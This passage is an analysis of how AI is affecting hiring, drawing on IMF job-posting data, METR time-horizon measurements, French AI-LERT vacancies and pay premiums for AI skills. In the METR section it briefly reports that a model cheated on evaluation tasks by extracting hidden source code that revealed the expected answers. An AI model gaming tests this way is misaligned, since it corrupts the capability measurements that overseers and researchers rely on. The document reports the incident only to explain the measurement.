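There is little evidence so far on how much business adopting firms take from others. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, which makes large shifts between competitors unlikely. In Denmark, adopters lost ground to non-adopters. Bonin and colleagues found that the effects were too small to detect in economy-wide employment. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the loss.

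### Firms and occupations together

The faster growth of adopting firms is compatible with the relative decline of nearly 10 percent in exposed occupations, because the first result compares firms and the second compares occupations. An example with invented changes in postings shows how both can hold:

| | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | More exposed relative to less exposed |
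|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms | +5% | +20% | −12.5% |
| Other firms | −10% | 0% | −10% |

Adopting firms increase their postings in exposed occupations while other firms cut theirs, as in the IMF's result. Yet exposed occupations fall further behind other occupations at adopting firms than at other firms. The IMF would need the figures in the last column to test whether AI is replacing workers. It has the data to calculate them, but neither Lee nor Webindia123 reports such a comparison.

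Most of the Asian decline probably came from firms that don't ask for AI skills. If the firms that do ask for them placed a fifth of all postings, their postings for exposed occupations would have had to fall by about half relative to other occupations to create an average gap of 10 percent. That is hard to reconcile with faster growth in the same occupations. Some of the firms that don't ask for AI skills use AI anyway, and others may have lost customers to competitors that use it. Others may have cut office recruitment because credit was expensive, which would be unrelated to AI.

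The IMF judges that the fall in exposed occupations has so far outweighed the new opportunities, according to Lee. If a government tried to reverse the fall by persuading every firm to adopt AI, those firms probably wouldn't all grow like the first 6 percent. Many of the early adopters were probably growing already, and if some grew by taking customers from slower competitors, not every firm can do the same.

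## Why did the decline stop deepening while AI kept improving?

In the 40 million job postings the IMF studied from 19 Asian economies, demand for workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by nearly 10 percent relative to other occupations and then stopped falling. According to Lee, the gap appeared when AI systems could do tasks that take a person about an hour. It did not widen as the systems progressed to tasks that take about a day.

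Bangkokbiznews reports that Kirti illustrated this progress in Bangkok with three examples. When ChatGPT came out, AI could answer a basic maths question, which takes a person a few seconds. Later it could find and fix errors in code, which might take a person an hour. Now it can build a machine-learning model that works out what drives a company's sales, which takes a person a full day.

The IMF's explanation is that employers still want people in these jobs but expect them to do more with AI. That may well be part of the answer, but the data end in April 2026, only weeks after the first measurements of how AI performs on day-long tasks. Newer figures from France show a decline that is still deepening.

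### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The IMF took its measure of AI capability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's task time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system can complete with a stated reliability. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

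METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. One way to write such a curve is:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)*

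Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *k* sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, an invented value. The system then has an 80 percent chance of completing a three-hour task, but it reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about seven minutes.

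An employer who wants to hand over work to AI without checking it needs a success rate nearer 99 percent than 50. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99 percent success, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Published time horizons rose quickly while the IMF's data were accumulating. The blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper gives the horizons of two models from early 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two later horizons. In June, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

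| Model | METR published its result | 50 percent time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 50 minutes | emptysqua.re |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours | emptysqua.re |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11.3 hours | METR |

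The last two values are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so few hard ones are left to measure their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure. If it had counted those attempts as successes, the estimate would have exceeded 270 hours. The similar values for February and June are therefore not evidence that AI stopped improving.

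Even the shorter horizons are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The speed of improvement hardly changed, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A one-hour horizon could then be anything from 26 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes.

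AI became much more capable at software tasks as it went from handling hour-long tasks to day-long ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Given this progress, the IMF is right to be surprised that postings did not fall further.

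### How long has the gap been flat?

The dates fit the IMF's description only loosely, because AI reached hour-long tasks partway through the decline rather than at its start. The gap began to open in 2024, but METR's first result near one hour dates from March 2025. With the doubling time of about seven months given in the blog's review, the best horizon a year earlier would have been only about 15 minutes.

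Day-long tasks are more of a problem. If a day means eight working hours, METR published no horizon that long until 20 February 2026, and the IMF's data end about two months later, in April. Within those two months, an employer would have had to try the new model, decide that it could do some of the work, and change a recruitment plan. The IMF's finding is therefore much better evidence about the move from one-hour to five-hour tasks than about day-long ones.

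The flat stretch may be short. Kirti described a fall in 2024 and 2025. If the gap widened evenly to 10 percent over those 24 months, it grew by about 0.4 percentage points a month. If it stopped widening at the end of 2025, the flat stretch covers only four months of data, and at the old pace the gap would have widened by less than 2 points in that time. Monthly postings are noisy enough to hide a change of that size. The pause would be more convincing if it began in mid-2025, but the published accounts aren't precise enough to show whether it did.

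The strongest current models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came out after the period the IMF study covers, so its result doesn't measure their effect on hiring.

### Do employers want more from the same people?

Kirti says the decline stopped deepening because employers have started to think differently about workers in exposed jobs. Liu quotes Kirti as saying, "They now want workers that can use AI to do more." Srinivasan and Scott gave the same interpretation in their blog post, according to Lee. As evidence, the IMF cites rising demand for AI skills in exposed occupations and faster growth at firms that ask for those skills.

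An invented example shows how better AI could leave hiring unchanged. A consultancy employs 10 analysts to write 100 reports a year. AI cuts the time each report takes by 10 percent, so the firm needs only 9 analysts. A better model then brings the total time saving to 25 percent. If clients still want 100 reports, the firm needs 7.5 analysts. But if reports become cheaper and clients order 120, it needs 9 again, which is still 10 percent below the original level.

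For this to explain the flat gap in Asia, the extra work must have roughly matched the time saved since 2025. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in April 2026 that national figures did not yet show productivity gains from AI, according to the Indian site Lokmat Times. If people in exposed jobs were producing far more with AI across whole economies, some of that should show up in those figures. The gains could still be real at a few firms, which would fit the 6 percent that ask for AI skills, but they are less likely to have held up demand everywhere else.

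### Slow adoption and other explanations

Gourinchas also said that the use of AI remained limited despite its striking progress. If most employers have yet to use recent models, those models' ability to do a day's work has little effect on hiring. With a one-year delay between a model's release and its use in an office, postings in April 2026 would reflect what AI could do in April 2025, when it had only just become able to do hour-long tasks.

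Evidence from Southeast Asia supports this. The ILO (2026), the United Nations' labour agency, found that people in technology and knowledge-intensive jobs used generative AI most at work, while its use was comparatively limited in many clerical and administrative jobs that are highly exposed to it. An IMF note on a workshop about AI also gives organisational bottlenecks as one reason rapid improvement in the best models may bring only limited near-term gains to the economy.

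Slow adoption alone would probably not flatten the gap, though, because the gap should still have grown slowly as more firms adopted AI each year. It would stop growing if adoption stalled, or if later adopters cut their recruitment less than early adopters did.

Part of the delay may come from how METR's tasks differ from real jobs. METR chooses tasks that people can do without knowing a project's history and that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing work that no program can score. METR's timings are comparable to those of a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. For these reasons, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Horizons may also be far shorter for other kinds of work than for software, which matters because many exposed workers are clerks and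 accountants.

The best models still have trouble with this kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI actually do. None of them, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has started to test judgement too. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR added tasks far longer than the old ones, and others without a clear right answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Meanwhile, progress on some other capabilities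 remained exponential. Models are easier to train where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. An employer who needs an analyst to decide which question to investigate may therefore gain little from a model that can code for a whole day.

Firms may also have paused before making further cuts. Leaving a vacancy unfilled when someone resigns is easy, but replacing the people who remain takes reorganisation and money. Lee expects firms to try out AI while business is good and use what they learn to cut staff in the next downturn, and one of the IMF's scenarios is similar. The gap would be flat in the meantime, as it was in April 2026, so the IMF's data can't count against this explanation.

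Finally, the number of postings may have held steady while their content changed. Suppose an occupation fell from 1,000 postings a month before ChatGPT to 900 and stayed there. In the first month of the flat period, 20 of the 900 ask for AI skills, and a year later 120 do. Postings that don't ask for those skills have dropped from 880 to 780, or 11 percent, although the total hasn't changed. The IMF reports that demand for AI skills is growing in exposed occupations, so something like this is probably happening, and the decline may have continued for people without those skills.

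Slow adoption is the most convincing reason hiring has not followed AI's progress more closely, and growing demand for people who can work with AI probably helped keep the gap flat. Neither is a strong reason to expect the gap to stay flat once employers adopt the models now on sale.

### A decline that is still deepening in France

The most direct challenge to the idea that the decline has ended comes from AI-LERT, a European indicator that Gibson (2026) describes in *AI and employment*, an article on the South African site IT-Online. Two organizations publish the indicator: Coface, a French company that insures businesses against customers who don't pay, and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs (OEM), a research group that the economist Axelle Arquié co-founded. Arquié wrote the study with Coface's Aurélien Duthoit.

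The analysis for France compares occupations within the same sector, using vacancies that employers register with France Travail, the public employment service. Before ChatGPT's release, there was no statistically significant link between exposure to AI and the growth of vacancies. A decline in the occupations most at risk began to appear in the third quarter of 2023 and has become more pronounced since. By the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release. The figures for Germany and Sweden were similar, at 10.8 and 10.2 percent.

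| | IMF | AI-LERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | About 40 million online postings, 19 Asian economies | Vacancies registered with France Travail |
| Latest data | April 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations in the same country, industry and month | Occupations 10 percentage points apart in exposure, in the same sector |
| Start of the decline | 2024 | Third quarter of 2023 |
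| Latest result | Nearly 10%, no longer growing | 12.4%, growing |
| Described by | Lee | Gibson |

The 12.4 percent and the IMF's 10 percent measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. In France, two occupations 20 points apart in exposure would differ by about 23 percent if the effect compounds. Dodini and Smith's estimate for Texas, about 8 percent by early 2025, is the closest in form but uses a different exposure score.

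The direction of change is easier to compare than the size. In France, the decline appeared in 2023 and was still growing three years later, while in Asia it began in 2024 and has levelled off. Some of the difference may come from the extra five months of French data, which cover a period when more capable models were available. Quarterly figures would show how much of the French decline's deepening happened after April 2026. If most of it happened earlier, France and Asia were already on different paths, and the later models can't be the reason.

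The measured gap in vacancies between more and less exposed occupations could also depend on how exposure is scored. The IMF's score derives from a 2021 index. Coface and the OEM built theirs by breaking tasks into elementary actions and scoring how exposed each action becomes in successive phases of AI development. Duthoit says the slowdown has gradually spread to new occupations. A score that accounts for more capable AI would put such occupations in the exposed group. An older score might class some of them as less exposed, and their falling vacancies would then make the gap look smaller.

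AI-LERT also has results for workers with different amounts of experience:

| Experience the vacancy asks for | Lower growth in vacancies |
|---|---|
| Less than one year | 14% |
| One to two years | 19.4% |
| Two to four years | 14.1% |
| More than four years | 16% |

The table suggests that the slowdown reaches well beyond beginners. The differences between these groups are not statistically significant, though, so it doesn't show that people with one to two years' experience fare worst. Studies of firms that adopted AI in the United States and elsewhere found instead that junior workers bore most of the loss. Oddly, all four figures are higher than the overall 12.4 percent, which could happen if many vacancies don't state how much experience they require and those vacancies declined less.

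In sales, accounting, human resources, IT, consultancy, law and research, vacancies were 20 to 35 percent below what their sectors' trends would suggest. Coface and the OEM put the shortfall at more than 100,000 vacancies a year. They extrapolated that figure from the third quarter of 2026, assuming the other quarters would be as weak. Manual trades, healthcare, security and cleaning showed no significant decline.

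The study doesn't establish that AI caused the decline, and Duthoit acknowledges that it can't isolate AI's contribution. It also relies on vacancies that employers choose to register with France Travail, the public employment agency. If law firms and consultancies moved their advertising to LinkedIn after 2022, registered vacancies for exposed jobs would fall even if recruitment did not. Germany and Sweden show similar results, which makes it less likely that a change in advertising in France alone explains the whole decline.

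Other evidence is mixed. The World Bank's estimates for the United States also grew each year, but the New York Fed found that the American gap stopped widening after 2023. The Asian data alone are not enough to conclude that the worst is over.

### A flat gap still means fewer jobs

Suppose the Asian gap does stay at 10 percent. Employment in exposed occupations could go on falling for years. Take an occupation with 1,000 workers, of whom 15 percent leave each year. Employers used to hire 150 people a year, which kept the number steady. They now hire 135, a reduction of 10 percent:

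| | Workers at start of year | Leave | Join | Workers at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 150 | 135 | 985 |
| Year 2 | 985 | 148 | 135 | 972 |
| Year 5 | 952 | 143 | 135 | 944 |
| Eventually | 900 | 135 | 135 | 900 |

The number of workers after *n* years is:

*workers = 900 + 100 × 0.85ⁿ*

After five years, the occupation has lost only a little over half of the 100 jobs it will eventually lose. Employment settles at 900 because 15 percent of 900 is 135, the number employers now hire.

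This calculation assumes that every hire corresponds to one posting, that hiring stays at 135, that employers dismiss nobody, and that the share of workers who leave never changes. The last assumption is the weakest, because people are less likely to resign when there are fewer jobs to move to. If the share leaving dropped from 15 to 13.5 percent, only 135 of the 1,000 would leave each year and employment wouldn't fall, though newcomers would still find 15 fewer openings a year.

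The example also treats the 10 percent as an actual fall in hiring, whereas the IMF measured a relative one. Suppose demand grows and employers raise hiring from 150 to 180 a year in a less exposed occupation, but only to 162 in an exposed one. If 15 percent of workers still leave each year, the first occupation grows towards 1,200 workers and the second towards 1,080. The exposed occupation again ends up 10 percent behind, but it has more workers than before. This may be happening in Southeast Asia, where the ILO found that employment in highly exposed occupations has kept growing, which is compatible with a relative decline in postings.

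### America's missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American job market, and RAISE US estimated in a November report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

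The report attributes the shortfall to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs. In the arithmetic for the 1,000-worker occupation, 15 jobs likewise disappeared in the first year without any layoffs. A loss of 700,000 jobs in about three and a half years is about 200,000 a year, which employers can easily reach by not replacing some of the workers who resign or retire. Unemployment may then rise little at first, because existing workers keep their jobs and graduates who can't get a first office job may take other work or stay in education.

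The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 50 million white-collar jobs when the pandemic began. After seven years, there would be about 55.1 million if they grew by 1.4 percent a year, and about 53.6 million if they grew by 1 percent. Changing the assumed growth rate by 0.4 percentage points could therefore create or remove a shortfall of 1.5 million. Basing the trend on the years before the pandemic does at least keep the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 from inflating it.

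The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US rightly present AI as only a possible cause. Employment began to fall in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release, so high interest rates and the end of the hiring boom more plausibly started the decline. AI could have prolonged it by giving managers a reason not to refill jobs they had first left open to save money.

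## Which AI skills do employers ask for, and what do they pay?

The IMF attributes the end of the decline partly to employers' growing demand for people who can work with AI. The skills range from everyday use of a chatbot to connecting AI with a company's own records. Employers advertise roughly 2 to 8 percent higher pay for these jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 3.6 to 6 percent higher pay in six Asia-Pacific economies. But few vacancies require AI skills so far. In the IMF's 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies, the new demand has not made up for the fall in postings for occupations exposed to AI.

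### Three groups of AI skills

Bangkokbiznews reports that the IMF found three groups of AI skills in 700 million job postings, but does not name the region the postings came from. 林 adds that Kirti described the groups while answering questions in Bangkok, so they may be a rough summary for an audience rather than categories the economists counted separately. Neither account gives a share for any group.

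The first group is general familiarity with AI and the ability to use it in ordinary work. An advertisement for an accounts assistant might ask for someone "comfortable using AI tools in daily tasks". (This and the other job-advertisement wording here are invented.) It is hard to tell what an employer means by such a phrase. A Taiwanese entry-level exam for a certificate in planning AI applications is more concrete. It covers data privacy and security, using generative AI tools, deciding whether to introduce them, and managing the risks.

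The second group covers more specialised skills, such as prompt engineering and working with AI agents. Prompt engineering means writing and testing instructions for an AI model until it reliably produces what the user needs. If an insurer tells a model only to summarise a claim, the summary may leave out the date of the accident. A better prompt includes a list of the facts needed, an example of a good summary and an instruction to flag any missing facts. An insurer might advertise for someone to "design, test and maintain prompts for our claims team".

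An AI agent with access to a company's software could match suppliers' invoices with orders, write to a supplier about a wrong amount and prepare the payment. An employer might ask for "experience building AI agents for invoice processing". Much of the skill is deciding which steps the agent may take alone and which a person must approve.

The third group of skills involves connecting AI to a company's own data. Kirti explained that many companies have never fully used the information and knowledge they have built up, so people who can make this connection could help them become more efficient. A common technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a bank employee asks what a customer must pay to repay a loan early, the software first searches the bank's documents for relevant passages. It then sends those passages to the model with the question, and the model bases its answer on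 the bank's current fees instead of what it learned in training. A posting might ask for someone to "build RAG systems over internal policy documents". That person would also have to remove outdated documents and make sure that employees can't retrieve files they aren't allowed to see.

Lee and Webindia123 report that the IMF's chapter on Asia names prompt engineering, RAG and agent building as skills in growing demand. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) calls prompt engineering and agent building new roles. But most employers who ask for these skills may be adding them to existing roles, as when a bank includes prompt engineering in its usual advertisement for an analyst.

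### Twice as common, or growing twice as fast?

According to Lee, employers ask for AI skills more often in exposed occupations, and increasingly so. Bangkokbiznews reports that demand for AI skills is twice as high in the occupations AI affects most as in others. But 林, who relies on a Thai site's report of Kirti's slides, describes a chart that shows the change in demand for skills after ChatGPT's release rather than the level of demand, with a larger change in the more exposed occupations.

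The two readings can be far apart, as this example with invented shares shows:

| | Postings asking for AI skills in 2022 | In 2026 | Increase | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 100% |
| Less exposed occupations | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1 point | 500% |

The increase in percentage points is twice as large in the more exposed occupations as in the less exposed ones, and the 2026 level is more than three times as high, but the growth rate is only a fifth as high. Kirti's "twice" more likely refers to the increase, because the chart started from ChatGPT's release. Programmers and data analysts probably started from a higher level, since some employers were asking them for machine learning well before 2022.

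The accounts of the IMF's October work don't give a growth rate or the percentage of postings in either group that ask for AI skills, so "twice" could mean 0.4 percent against 0.2 percent, or 20 percent against 10 percent.

Other studies suggest that few job postings require AI skills. The World Bank's *Competency*, a chapter on digital skills, puts the share of online vacancies that required them at 1.5 percent worldwide from 2021 to 2024. In the United States, Jaumotte and colleagues found that the share rose from under 1 percent before 2015 to almost 5 percent in the first half of 2025. The share was below 2 percent in Brazil and South Africa in 2024. If 2 percent of postings in Asia required AI skills, half of all postings were in exposed occupations, and those occupations required AI skills twice as often as others, the share in exposed occupations would be about 2.7 percent. The figure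 for 2026 may well be higher, because employers' interest in AI has grown since these studies ended.

Growth rates differ even more than shares. In Singapore, demand for AI skills more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, according to Human Resources Online's *Digital skills in Singapore command a 30% wage premium, new report finds*. *Competency* reports that postings requiring AI skills grew much more slowly between 2021 and 2024, by 2 percent in high-income countries, 16 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 11 percent in lower-middle-income countries. The starting year may explain part of the contrast. Hiring was booming in 2021, and if total vacancies later fell, the share requiring AI skills could rise even if the number of such vacancies hardly changed. For example, if a country went from 100 such vacancies among 10,000 to 102 among 8,000, the number would grow by 2 percent, while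 the share would rise from 1 percent to almost 1.3 percent.

### How software finds a skill in an advertisement

The older way to identify skills is to search each posting for words and phrases on a list. Lightcast, which supplied the data for the IMF's January 2026 staff note, keeps a list of more than 30,000 skills. In 2024, the listed skills that appeared most often in postings for American data analysts included communication, problem solving, SQL (a database language) and Tableau (a program for exploring data).

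A keyword search takes little computing power and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. Many companies end their job advertisements with a paragraph about themselves. If a logistics firm describes itself there as "powered by AI", a crude search will count the firm's receptionist job as requiring AI skills.

A large language model can use the whole advertisement, so it is more likely to classify the receptionist's job as not needing AI skills. It can also detect a request that avoids the usual terms, such as "able to get good drafts out of a chatbot". But its output may change with a new version of the model or a small change in the instructions, so researchers need to check a sample by hand.

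Jaumotte and colleagues combined the two methods. They took the skills Lightcast had identified and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, sort the new ones into skills for developing AI, skills for using it, and skills unrelated to it. A given skill therefore gets the same label in every posting that lists it. Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues had a language model classify the postings themselves in *Skills That Pay*, the Asian Development Bank's study of Indeed postings, so the same word can count differently in two postings.

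Small errors can greatly distort the measured share of postings that ask for a rare skill. Suppose 20 of 1,000 postings require AI skills. If the software finds all 20 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 980, it will count about 30, or 3 percent of postings instead of 2 percent. The same error rate would barely affect the result for a common skill such as communication.

Fashionable wording can raise the count even when the work stays the same. A company that used to advertise for a "chatbot developer" may now advertise for an "AI agent developer" to do much the same job. Recruiters also copy each other's postings, and if they ask ChatGPT to draft one, it may include AI skills that the manager never requested. Such changes are probably more common in software and marketing than in catering, so they could inflate both the total and the difference between exposed and other occupations.

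The count could also become too low. Employers rarely ask office workers for email skills, because they assume everyone has them. If AI becomes as ordinary as email, employers will stop asking for general familiarity with it in job postings, even as its use keeps growing.

Advertised pay gives some indication of whether employers need the AI skills they list or are following a fashion. Adding "AI skills" to an advertisement is free, but employers have less reason to offer a higher salary if those skills make no difference to the job.

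### What new skills pay in Britain and America

In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, the January staff note, Jaumotte and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 10 postings in advanced economies and about 1 in 20 in emerging markets require at least one new skill. The postings came from Brazil, Denmark, Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the results do not cover Asia.

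The economists called a skill new if less than 1 percent of all the American postings that listed it from 2010 to 2024 dated from 2010 or 2011. Many new skills have nothing to do with AI, such as remote care for patients, managing a company's social media accounts and using Amazon's cloud services. More than half of new skills are in information technology, and nearly a third of those are AI skills. The figure of 1 in 10 is therefore not the share of jobs that require AI.

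Jaumotte and colleagues estimated what employers pay for a new skill using postings from 2020 to 2024 that stated a wage. They compared vacancies from the same year and county, in the same narrowly defined industry and occupation, and with the same number of listed skills. Demanding jobs list more requirements, so without that last condition the estimate could partly reflect how demanding a job is.

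| Skills in the posting | Higher pay, United Kingdom | Higher pay, United States |
|---|---|---|
| At least one new skill | 3–3.4% | 3–3.4% |
| Four or more new skills | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| New skill in using AI | 7.5–8% | Close to 2% |
| New skill in developing AI | 7.5–8% | Above 8% |

For an American job that pays $60,000 a year, the premium is about $1,200 for using AI and about $5,000 for developing it. New skills unrelated to AI carry a premium of about 2.5 percent in the United States, slightly more than using AI does. One likely reason developing AI pays more than using it is that many people can learn to use a chatbot in a few weeks, while few can build a model. It is less clear why British employers pay as much for using AI as for developing it.

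American employers ask for skill in using AI more often than skill in developing it, although skill in using it pays less. In 2024, about half of the postings with AI skills mentioned only using AI, a quarter mentioned only developing it, and a quarter mentioned both. Among American postings, 16.8 percent of those with newly emerging job titles listed a new skill, compared with 8.8 percent of those with established titles, but the postings with emerging titles did not offer higher pay.

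### Fewer jobs where AI skills spread

Higher pay for some workers can come with fewer jobs for others, so Jaumotte and colleagues looked at wages and employment across American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. From 2013 to 2023, each additional percentage point in the share of postings that asked for new skills of any kind raised wages by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent.

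Fast-growing regions may adopt new skills because they are growing, so the economists relied on predicted adoption instead. They based the predictions on each region's mix of occupations in 2000 and the skills employers in California and the United Kingdom were already requesting in 2013. A region with many jobs of the kind that later required new skills in California should have adopted them sooner, whatever its own economy was doing at the time.

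New AI skills on their own did not raise total employment. Where demand for those skills was high, employment after five years was 3.6 percent lower in occupations that are exposed to AI and have low complementarity with it. Georgieva (2026), in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, says routine office jobs are among those under pressure.

The 3.6 percent is a relative difference, like the fall in Asian postings, so employment may have grown in both kinds of region. AI replacing workers would explain the gap. For example, an insurer that hires someone to automate claims may not hire new claims clerks when existing ones leave. But employers may also have moved routine office work to cheaper regions from expensive technology centres, which tend to adopt AI early. Those jobs would still exist, so the loss for the whole country would be smaller than 3.6 percent.

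The timing also limits what the result can show about ChatGPT. A study published in January 2026 can follow a region for five years only if AI skills appeared there by about 2020, when they mostly concerned machine learning and data analysis. Language models could have affected only the last part of those five years, so the result is better evidence about the previous generation of AI than about the systems employers were buying in 2026.

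### What employers pay in Asia and the Pacific

The Asian Development Bank's study is the closest Asian counterpart. Adrjan and colleagues distinguish using existing AI from developing AI systems. Using AI includes working with a chatbot, but also connecting software to another company's model and writing programs with machine-learning libraries, which are collections of ready-made code.

The IMF draws the line between developing and using AI differently from the Asian Development Bank. Jaumotte and colleagues count PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as a skill for developing AI. A programmer who uses it to adapt an existing model could therefore be a developer in the IMF's data and a user in the bank's, so the two studies' pay figures for "using AI" measure different things.

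Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, worked on the study and reports the average pay premiums for the six economies. Compared with jobs that need no digital skills, advertised pay is about 3.6 percent higher for basic digital skills, 11 percent for intermediate ones and 26 percent for advanced ones. AI skills add another 3.6 to 6 percent.

A job that would pay $1,000 a month without any digital skills would pay $1,260 with advanced digital skills, and between $1,305 and $1,336 with AI skills as well, if the premiums multiply. Most of the extra pay is for being good with computers in general. As far as these averages apply to individuals, someone who can hardly use a spreadsheet would gain much more from learning basic data analysis than from a course in writing prompts.

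The pay premium for digital skills varies between countries. Jobs in Singapore that require advanced digital skills offer 30.1 percent more than similar jobs that require less digital proficiency, according to Human Resources Online. The comparison jobs still require some digital skills, so the premium over jobs that require none is presumably larger. *Digital skills lift Australian wages by 26%, new study finds* (Tarre, 2026) gives a premium of up to 26 percent for Australia, where almost nine in ten job advertisements now require digital proficiency. Unless the researchers compare jobs within occupations, the Australian comparison is therefore increasingly with an unusual group of jobs, such as fruit picking and cleaning.

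The postings end in December 2024, before the most capable agents existed. Employers may since have raised pay for people who can build with AI. Pay for only using it could have fallen as more applicants learned how.

### Is the premium for the skill?

Jobs that require AI skills could pay more because the skill is valuable, because high-paying firms are the ones that ask for it, or because employers want a different kind of person for those jobs. A simple average mixes all of these. In the following invented example, a large bank and a small lender each advertise 200 analyst jobs, and both pay 4 percent more for AI skills:

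| | Monthly pay without AI skills | Monthly pay with AI skills | Postings without | Postings with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | $2,000 | $2,080 | 40 | 160 |
| Small lender | $1,500 | $1,560 | 160 | 40 |
| **Average** | **$1,600** | **$1,976** | **200** | **200** |

The average analyst job with AI skills pays 23.5 percent more than one without. Nearly all of that difference exists because the bank, which pays everyone well, placed most of the ads that mention AI. An analyst at the small lender who learned to use AI would therefore gain much less than 23.5 percent.

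Researchers can remove the effect of the firm by comparing postings for the same role at the same employer. Tarre reports that the pay gap for digital skills in Australia remains in such a comparison, so differences between employers don't fully explain it. The IMF's American and British estimates compare vacancies within a county, industry and occupation, but Jaumotte and colleagues don't describe a control for the employer. They also found that young, innovative firms with easier access to finance help drive demand for new skills. If those firms pay more for every job than other firms in the same county and industry, some of the 2 to 8 percent pay premium is due to the employer rather than the skills.

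The effect of AI skills on pay is harder to separate from the kind of worker an employer wants. If the bank asks for AI skills mainly in advertisements for analysts with five years' experience, the extra pay may be for the experience. Comparing jobs with the same title helps only partly, since "analyst" can cover both a beginner and someone who runs a small team. An employer may also mention AI to attract quick, curious applicants and pay more to get them, whether or not the job involves much AI.

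Job advertisements contain no information about the people who are eventually hired. A better test would follow the same workers before and after they learned to use AI. An even better one would be for an employer with more applicants than places on an AI course to choose by lottery and compare the two groups' pay a few years later. Until someone does this in Asia, the 3.6 to 6 percent is best read as the extra pay employers offer for jobs that involve AI, and the gain from taking a course is probably smaller.

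### Do the new requests make up for the lost postings?

Postings that ask for AI skills don't offset the fall of nearly 10 percent in postings for exposed occupations, because that figure already includes them. When a company in one of the 19 Asian economies advertises for a programmer who can build agents, the advertisement counts as a posting for a programmer. Adding it again as demand for AI skills would count the same vacancy twice.

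Suppose exposed occupations would have had 1,000 postings if they had kept pace with other occupations, but they have 900, and 5 percent of those, or 45, ask for AI skills. At one extreme, all 45 are new jobs that exist only because of AI, and these occupations have 145 fewer postings for other work than if they had kept pace. At the other extreme, all 45 are existing jobs whose advertisements now ask for AI skills, and AI has created no vacancies. The total is 100 postings short in both cases. To close that gap with new AI jobs alone, employers would have to more than triple the number of postings that ask for AI skills, from 45 to 145.

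Jaumotte and colleagues found that, across the six countries they studied, vacancies tended to grow faster in occupations where employers asked for more new skills. American software developers were an exception. Their work involves many new skills, but their share of postings shrank between 2021 and 2024.

AI could also create work outside the exposed occupations, for example for electricians who wire data centres. Those jobs would help the labour market as a whole, but in the IMF's comparison they would raise postings in the less exposed group and make the relative decline in exposed occupations look worse. Lee reports the chapter's judgement that lost hiring has so far outweighed the new opportunities. That judgement is therefore more secure for exposed occupations than for total employment, and it can be true alongside Georgieva's statement, written on the day the chapter came out, that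 there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market".

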